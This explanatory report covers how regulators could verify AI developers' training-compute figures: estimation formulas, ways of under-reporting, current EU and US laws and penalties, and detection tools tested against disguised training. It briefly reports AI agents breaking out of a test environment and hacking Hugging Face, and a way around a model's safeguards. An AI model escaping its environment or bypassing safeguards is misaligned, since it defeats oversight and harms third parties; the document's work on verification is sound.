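# Enforcing limits on AI training compute when regulators cannot see everything: audits, penalties and truthful reporting

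## What is a compute limit, and why would a developer under-report?

A compute limit is a rule that forbids a company from training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation, or requires a regulator's approval to do so. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model performs well on a large body of examples. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and some of their abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, are dangerous if misused. Lawmakers have therefore begun to write quantities of computation into AI laws and proposals.

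A regulator cannot watch every chip, though, and relies mostly on developers to report how much computation they used. A developer that wants to appear under the limit can report less than it used. The practical problem is making truthful reporting the better option for the developer. No government has yet enforced a hard limit, so the evidence has to come from related sources: the economic theory of enforcement, tests of detection tools, the AI laws now in force, and field studies of how taxpayers, polluters and employers behave under inspection.

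### Counting operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. "Compute" here means the number of such operations a computation uses. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). About 53,000 of these chips, running at that speed for a week, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

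Nobody counts the operations one by one. Developers estimate them, usually in one of two ways. The first starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, hence the six. This holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that switch on only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. The formula is cruder than it needs to be and still works well. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. (The study shares its main title with Heim and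 Koessler's paper, and Heim worked on both.)

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, using 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for thirty days. The first formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 4% under the EU line. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second, so the chips could have performed at most 2.05 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 8.2 × 10²⁴ at 40% utilisation, 18% under the line,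 but 1.03 × 10²⁵ at 50%, the figure in the Commission's worked examples, which puts the model over. The total reaches the line at just under 49%. Across the range of utilisation that Erben and colleagues regard as normal, it runs from 4.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Chips of this kind run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that puts the wrong rated speed into the formula will get a compute estimate that is off by a factor of about two.

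Erben and colleagues compared the methods of estimating training compute for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission lets a developer use any method, provided that in its best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Taken literally, this would let a developer report 7.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a run that reached 10²⁵.

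### A limit and a threshold

The EU figure is a reporting threshold. A developer that exceeds it must notify the regulator and meet extra duties, but may still train the model. A compute limit would prohibit the training or require permission first. The two can use the same number and formulas, and writers sometimes confuse them, but the measurement has very different consequences under each.

Most published arguments for using compute in regulation are arguments for thresholds. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look, and they argue that compute alone should generally not decide what precautions a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position. A rough proxy is good enough for a filter because someone looks again afterwards, so the developer of a harmless model that gets caught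 only faces some paperwork and an evaluation. A hard limit would stop that model from being built, with no second look unless the rule provides for one. These arguments therefore do not automatically apply to limits, and someone who favours a limit needs to explain why a rough proxy is good enough for that too.

Regulators settled on compute largely because the alternatives are worse. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model only after training it, and can arrange for the model to do badly on the test. Compute also combines model size and the amount of data in one number, which is why the European Commission says it uses it. It tracks cost as well. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about $7 million, so a threshold at that level leaves students and most small firms out of scope. Finally, using that much compute leaves physical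 traces. Llama 3.1 405B needed 16,384 H100s, which somebody had to sell, house and power, and when a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has billing records.

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, as the European Commission acknowledges. Algorithms improve every year, so developers get more out of the same number of operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A regulator could therefore enforce a compute limit perfectly and still miss some of what it was worried about. This matters for deciding where to set the limit, or whether to have one, which is a separate issue from whether developers report truthfully.

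### Ways of reporting too little

Under-reporting means declaring less training compute than the developer used. The crudest form is to leave out a run. A developer can also split a run so that it looks like several smaller ones, or label training as other work, such as research experiments or serving customers. Or it can report all the work but count it in a way that gives a lower total.

Erben and colleagues treat undeclared training runs as a separate problem, and for enforcement they are. An inspector can check a report that is too low against other records, but when a developer doesn't report a run at all, there is no report to check and the regulator first has to find out that the run happened. How often it could do so depends on the detection tools.

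Splitting and relabelling help a developer under-report only because the rules treat some kinds of work differently from others. The European Commission does not count compute used to evaluate a finished model, or for exploratory research that improves a developer's methods without feeding into the model itself. These exemptions are sensible, since counting every failed experiment would punish careful research, but they also give developers a reason to label other work as exempt. The Commission closes one gap by requiring a developer that merges several models to add up the compute used for all of them. For some combined models, Erben and colleagues would instead count only the largest component, though they concede that this could let a developer hide operations.

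Favourable counting is the hardest form to judge because experts disagree about what to count, mostly over fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it according to how well it did. Synthetic data is training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, leaving out all three. Erben and colleagues would count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because they change the model's parameters directly, but not synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. The European Commission counts all three, except for publicly accessible synthetic data, and includes samples that the developer generated and threw away.

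A model might use 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its main run, 2.5 × 10²⁴ in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁴ in generating private synthetic data. Its total is 6.5 × 10²⁴ by the first convention, 9 × 10²⁴ by the second and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the third, and only the third total is over the EU threshold. Lennart Heim endorsed both of the first two conventions, about a year apart, so it would be odd to treat a developer as a cheat for preferring one of them.

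These choices used to matter less. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning added only about 1% to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. They cite an estimate of around 20% for everything after the main training run of DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step.

A workable way to tell a lie from an honest dispute is to check whether the two sides agree about what the chips did. In an honest dispute, the developer discloses the work and its method, and the argument is over which operations the rule covers. A developer that misstates or conceals the work itself is lying. For example, a developer that forecasts 40% utilisation before training and achieves 50% has made an ordinary error. If it still reports 40% when its logs show 50%, it is lying, even though 40% is a normal figure. The European Commission asks developers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties, which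 makes the test usable.

A developer can also lower its reported compute without breaking the counting rules by arranging its work to suit them, much like tax avoidance. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), a workshop paper, proposes seven principles for accounting standards that would leave less room for this without discouraging developers from reducing risks. These aims conflict, because counting safety training towards the total gives a developer near the limit a reason to skimp on it, while exempting it will lead developers to label a good deal of other training as safety training. Erben and colleagues oppose the exemption because the two kinds of training are often hard to tell apart.

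Ignorance is a weak excuse for under-reporting the largest runs, because developers plan before committing thousands of chips for months. Erben and colleagues think a developer can estimate a run's total compute with high confidence by the time it commits the chips, up to two weeks before the run begins.

### What a developer gains and risks

A developer that reports a training run above the EU threshold has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and secure the system against theft. Hiding the run avoids this work. It also avoids disclosure, which some developers may mind more. To support its compute estimate, a developer may have to reveal the model's architecture and the amount of training data, which developers tend to regard as trade secrets.

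A developer might also under-report to avoid delay. The largest training runs usually last two to four months, so waiting two months for a regulator's approval would add at least half as much time again. Meanwhile, competitors could pull ahead. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to figures that Erben and colleagues reproduce. If that pace held, a developer that stayed at a fixed limit for a year while a rival secretly kept growing would end up with a quarter or a fifth of the rival's compute. Suspecting that a rival is already cheating could therefore be enough to make a developer consider it too.

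The gain from hiding, G, is what under-reporting is worth to the developer in money. It depends heavily on the kind of rule. Under a reporting threshold, a developer that tells the truth still gets its model, so G is roughly the cost of the duties and the delay. Under a limit, a truthful developer may not get the model at all, so G approaches the model's full commercial value. A limit will therefore probably need far stronger enforcement than a threshold set at the same number.

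The penalty, F, weighs against under-reporting. It is the full loss from a sanction, including the fine and any loss of licences, contracts or market access. A developer that hides a large training run also relies on everyone who worked on it staying silent, and on nobody questioning why the finished model performs so well for its declared size.

This account of motives is inferred from the burdens the rules impose, not from records of developers caught under-reporting. Developers also sometimes want to look large. Meta, for example, publicly announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Such announcements carry little risk while little depends on the number, but they may become rarer as more comes to depend on it.

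### Imperfect monitoring

A regulator that checks a report can miss a violation or find one where there was none. When monitoring is imperfect, both errors happen at some rate, and reducing one often increases the other.

A regulator that has a reliable hardware figure for a training run can compare it with the total the developer declared, but it must decide how large a gap to treat as a violation. Erben and colleagues, writing about gaps between a developer's own two estimates, suggest treating more than tenfold as implausible. Under that cut-off, a developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared 9 × 10²⁴ would pass. A cut-off of 1.4 would catch that developer but also flag many honest ones, because the two estimation methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average even when nobody has an evident reason to lie.

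Two rates describe how good an audit is. The detection rate, d, is the chance that an audit of a developer who hid a run leads to a sanction. The false finding rate, e, is the chance that an audit of an honest developer leads to one. A perfect audit would have d = 1 and e = 0. Violations by developers the regulator never audits go unpunished, however good its audits are.

False findings are unfair to developers and weaken their incentive to be honest, because a developer that expects to be punished whatever it reports has less to lose by lying. Vague counting rules make this worse. If the regulator has never settled whether synthetic data counts, some of the violations it finds will really be disagreements about what to count. It could lower e by publishing a clear rule, without hiring more inspectors.

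## What must developers report today, and what does a false report cost?

The AI laws now in force in the European Union and California, and the one that takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027, use the amount of training compute to decide which developers must document their models, publish some of the documents and tell the government when something goes wrong. None of these laws caps training compute. Only the EU law plainly requires a compute figure, and only the EU law plainly makes a false one an offence in itself. These findings are based on the legal texts and on press and law-firm accounts of how officials have used them.

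### The European Union

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information that shows the model crosses this threshold. In the same notice, the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

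Most models below the 10²⁵ line also have a compute figure on file. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, a general-purpose model's technical documentation must include the compute and time used for training. The developer keeps this documentation and gives it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that does not report a model because it claims to be just under 10²⁵ has therefore still recorded a figure that officials can compare with other records.

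The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and if these do not settle whether the developer complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model, which can include source code. To check a compute figure, an inspector would also want records of chip purchases and data-centre logs, but it is unclear whether access to the model would cover these. The power to demand documents seems a better way to get them.

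Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request. Failing to notify properly is a separate breach of the Act with the same maximum fine. Because negligence is enough, a developer can't excuse a false figure by saying that nobody checked the utilisation logs, but an honest estimate within the Commission's 30% tolerance should be safe.

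### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. Its main duties began in January 2026. The threshold is ten times the EU figure, and 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about two months to reach it. Because the definition includes integer operations, developers cannot leave out training done in whole-number formats when they count.

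SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but its text does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations on the main run, 2.5 × 10²⁵ on later training and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating private synthetic data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the European Commission's method, which includes the synthetic data. It is 9 × 10²⁵ if only the items listed in SB 53 count, and in that case the law does not cover the model.

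In California, a developer over the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and similar details. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers do not have to declare how much compute they used, but by publishing these documents they in effect declare that they are over the threshold. Under-reporting would therefore mostly consist of not publishing them.

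The clause on false statements forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A lie about compute would fall under the clause only if a court agreed that it was also a lie about one of those subjects. If a large developer hid a training run above 10²⁶ operations and released the model, it would be easier to charge the developer with failing to publish the documents the release required.

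SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. The Attorney General might still be able to sue such a company under more general laws.

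No agency has the job of inspecting developers. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but no official has a routine right to read training logs. An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee delayed them until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, and the final text does not require them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone selling an audit of compliance with state AI law will have to register, but developers do not have to buy one.

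*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify what they claim. So far, companies' claims about compute are largely taken on trust. The California Legislature recognised this difficulty and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders currently have difficulty verifying whether a model crosses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

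### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10²⁶ threshold, counting rule and clause on false statements as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that aligned it with California's law in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One amendment replaced the compute test for a "large" frontier developer with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easier to check because accountants already audit it, but compute still determines who counts as a frontier developer.

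New York's main addition is a disclosure statement. From January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing one with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statute lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but the office can require more, so it could ask for training compute. A false figure would then be an offence. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or fails to correct false information, which comes to $365,000 for a full year.

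For other breaches, such as failing to publish a required document, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This is a mild escalation rule, where a past violation raises later penalties or scrutiny. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. These audits might not check compute, since an auditor could examine a developer's safety procedures thoroughly without adding up its chip-hours. Their value also depends on who pays the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see.

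The three laws with a clear compute line compare as follows.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Applies | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Must the developer declare a compute figure? | Yes, in the notification and the technical documentation | No | Only if the state office asks for one |
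| Who can check? | European Commission, through document requests and evaluations | Attorney General, by investigation and lawsuit | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |
| Is a false compute figure an offence? | Yes | Only if it also misleads about risk or the developer's framework | Yes, if the office has asked for it; otherwise as in California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for an unfiled or false disclosure statement |

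For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of a year's sales. Whether fines of these sizes deter false reports also depends on the chance of getting caught.

### Federal rules

The US federal government came close to collecting compute figures directly. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from owners of very large computing clusters and from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024, the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. They would have covered current training runs and those planned for the next six months, and companies would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the proposal.

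The federal government has dropped another 10²⁶ threshold. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 used it to identify "controlled models", which would have faced a number of requirements (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

The same document that rescinded it introduced a rule based on hardware capacity instead of training runs. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "Total Processing Performance" to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. This covers renting out computing power remotely as well as supplying it on site. If a data centre starts serving such companies later,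 its owner or operator has to get a licence, and centres that were already doing so on a large scale have 90 days.

Total Processing Performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The rule's threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 50% utilisation, these would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than eight years to perform 10²⁶. The rule is therefore much stricter than any of the AI laws in terms of what a customer could train.

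It is also simpler to apply. An official has to know how many chips a data centre has and who is renting them, but does not have to settle what utilisation the chips achieved or whether synthetic data counts. A customer that operates through other companies can be hard to identify, so under the rule the Commerce Department expects chip suppliers to find out how foreign data centres vet their customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the department presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the problem before going ahead.

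Because the rule is so simple, it also covers companies that don't intend to train a large model, with a narrow exclusion for commercial recommendation systems that do not generate content. And since it is an export control, it does nothing about an American developer that trains in the United States and under-reports.

Congress has passed no equivalent of the state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Representative Lori Trahan was still revising the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, at the start of December 2026 and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would override only less strict state laws and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would use daily fines, which have the advantage of growing for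 as long as a developer keeps up a false report. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Rules on chips may become law sooner. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them remotely.

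### Is 10²⁶ too high?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, reportedly said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that Anthropic had proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. If he is right, most of a leading developer's models that year fell outside SB 53's central definition, and Anthropic could have left them unreported without concealing anything the law required it to disclose.

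The claim is plausible. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, said in a note to one of his articles that Anthropic had told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though later models would be much bigger. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted the note on his blog. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 across all developers. But SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish the figures, so outsiders can't use its filings to confirm the claim. Whether the claim holds may also depend on the counting method, such as whether Anthropic included the compute it spent on synthetic data.

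Anthropic has wanted wider coverage since at least September 2025. When it endorsed SB 53 that month, it asked for the compute threshold to cover more in future, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*, an article produced with help from AI. A developer that asks for a threshold low enough to cover its own models has no obvious motive to exaggerate how many models that threshold would cover. Still, the California Legislature noted that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so a lower threshold would be less of a burden for Anthropic than for a company that has no framework.

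The main argument against a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the number of models it would cover. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed it by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, and Epoch AI expected more than 200 above 10²⁶ by 2030. A state office that could examine ten models a year closely would have to be much more selective if a few hundred were covered.

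For a transparency duty, the case for the lower threshold seems stronger. SB 53's most demanding requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small developer covered by a 10²⁵ threshold would mainly have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents. The same reasoning would not justify capping training compute at 10²⁵.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator is publicly known to have penalised a developer for misreporting training compute. California has had the most time to do so. The EU's powers are a few months old, New York's law has not yet taken effect, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away.

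In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office told the magazine only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July in which its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Press accounts of the complaint mention the state's public-nuisance and unfair-competition laws but not SB 53. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered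 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. Those demands could cost OpenAI far more than the fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

The investigation also gives some idea of how well a state can get information from a developer. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. Two months later, his office was still complaining that the company had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This followed an incident that OpenAI had itself disclosed, and an investigator looking for an undisclosed training run would start with much less information.

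Federal officials have used export controls more forcefully. According to Zvi's *AI #173*, the White House used them in June 2026 to take two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, out of service. The stated reason was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, not the amount of compute behind the models.

Enforcement against hardware suppliers has been slower. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling restricted chips, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies about a year later, on 23 November 2026. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times report that the handover followed contact from lawyers for Nvidia, which counted Megaspeed as a major customer. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

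California may soon require developers to report more. On 18 November, a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended new powers over AI systems that design other AI systems. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists a power to cap the development and use of such systems, along with independent verification at every stage, including training. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If legislators adopt this requirement, California will collect a compute figure for the first time. The figure would cover only part of a developer's computing, so a developer could lower it by labelling the work as something else.

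## How much hidden training can a regulator detect?

How much hidden training a regulator can detect depends mostly on whether it knows about the chips. If the chips are declared, an inspector can attach instruments and compare the readings with what the developer claims to be running. Researchers have had good results with this in the laboratory. If the chips are undeclared, the regulator has to find them first. Only desk studies have examined this, and they suggest that a regulator would probably notice a very large site but could miss a smaller one that is still big enough to matter.

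### Declared hardware

Training uses chips differently from other work. Four of every six operations in training correct the model's parameters, and the other two make predictions. Inference, in which a finished model answers users, only makes predictions. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation per token, and the difference shows up in how a chip draws power and uses memory.

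In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether the readings that Nvidia chips already produce are enough to detect hidden training. They recorded nine signals once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic in and out of the chip. These signals don't reveal an AI model's parameters or training data, which should make developers less reluctant to share them. The dataset covers 1,404 runs of about 160 workloads on nine types of GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Some runs were training, some were inference, and others were non-AI work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

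Rahman and Tajdari then built a classifier that labels short windows of readings, usually 30 seconds long, by combining the votes of 400 decision trees. It labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly, recognising 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). When they left one GPU model out of the data and tested the classifier on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was still at least 99.4%. A regulator might therefore not need a new classifier for every new chip.

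Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between disguising training and improving the classifier. It detected an average of 92% of the training under types of disguise that were missing from the data it learned from, but less than half under the hardest type, which they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Once they added examples of a disguise to the data, the classifier caught it every time. A regulator would have to keep updating its classifier and keep the details secret. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch than training on one, which helps because large runs need thousands of chips. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time, all made by Nvidia.

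The more basic weakness is that software under the operator's control reports the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that current GPUs keep no tamper-evident record of their use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that nobody does this. To make the assumption safe, they want chips that protect the readings at the source, sign them before sending them on, and prove that the monitoring software is genuine. The problem is smaller when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud provider controls the host computer rather than the developer.

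An auditor could also measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its data. They also tried four disguises, testing the classifier on each one after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught between 48% and 88%, but an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so a run that should take three months would take between four and ten. A developer racing competitors might find that delay unacceptable even if nobody detected the training.

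In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded what the declared work looks like and had a monitor raise an alarm at anything else, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These results depend heavily on the original recording. If it leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor can sound the alarm almost constantly, though the inspector then at least knows that something is wrong. A corrupt recording can cause the monitor to miss hidden training without any sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

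One false alarm in 8.8 hours is few for one chip, but at that rate the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would produce about 1,860 an hour. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a single alarm on a single chip. An inspector could ignore alarms that affect only a few chips at a time, because a large training run would set off thousands together. That seems sensible, but Kimpson's test could not evaluate it. Probes also need physical access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would need to monitor the probes on site continuously. Fitting probes to a random sample of chips would cost less.

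### Split workloads

A cloud provider can use a classifier to identify jobs that are probably training, but not to determine whether a job is part of a larger run. Banks have a similar problem with customers who break a large payment into small ones to stay under a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud providers could link the parts of a split training run much as banks link payments.

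In Seferis and Fist's scheme, a provider checks each job's total operations, operations per second and data traffic between servers. If all three are high, the provider treats the job as training. If only some are, it treats the job as possible training. A second calculation adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including those at other providers. If the combined amount or rate of computation is too high, the scheme calls for an inspection. Seferis and Fist suggest a low cut-off for a single job, 10²⁴ operations for a legal threshold of 10²⁶, so that fairly small parts of a run still count.

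The scheme depends on five assumptions, and they discuss how far each one holds.

| Assumption | Does it hold today? |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the largest training runs | Yes, they expect, because the equipment is so expensive |
| Providers can measure each job without seeing the customer's code or data | Mostly: they already collect most of the measurements, but only some collect detailed data on chip activity |
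| Providers know who their customers are | Largely: they already record names, billing details and internet addresses |
| Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body | Only in part |
| Developers want to finish training a leading model within about 18 months | Probably: a typical run takes about 100 days |

The fourth assumption is the main obstacle. A provider that knows only about its own jobs can't add up the compute for a run split across several providers. Seferis and Fist consider this more a political problem than a technical one, since the providers already have most of the data. The quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have collected some of the same information.

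I would be more doubtful than they are about the third assumption, too.

The calculation only works if the provider attributes all of a developer's jobs to the same customer, but a billing name does not always show who controls a customer. The scheme also doesn't cover developers that own their data centres unless they report their own jobs.

Seferis and Fist would accept many false alarms because, they argue, so few companies can afford the largest runs that extra inspections would be cheap. They also argue that their algorithms would work, but they did not run them on real providers' records. Their paper therefore supports the claim that linking split workloads is feasible but gives no detection rate.

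### Recording network traffic

Classifiers and probes have to catch training while it happens, but a record of network traffic would let an auditor check a developer's account months later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a device that sits on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. For each batch of traffic, the device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal it. The regulator keeps these hashes while the data stays with the developer.

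Later, the regulator can pick a hash and demand the matching data. The developer can't substitute a cleaned-up version, because its hash would be different. A secure facility would then rerun the declared work to check whether it produces that traffic, without showing the data to the regulator. The post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a complete system of this kind, in which the regulator challenges a random subset of the records to keep the cost down.

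A developer could still train a model secretly inside the cluster, but the method would make it hard to get the model out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a developer could secretly send a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster in under three days. Making the results of AI computations exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage. The design also assumes that inspectors watch the building for other connections. Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months.

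### When most flags are false

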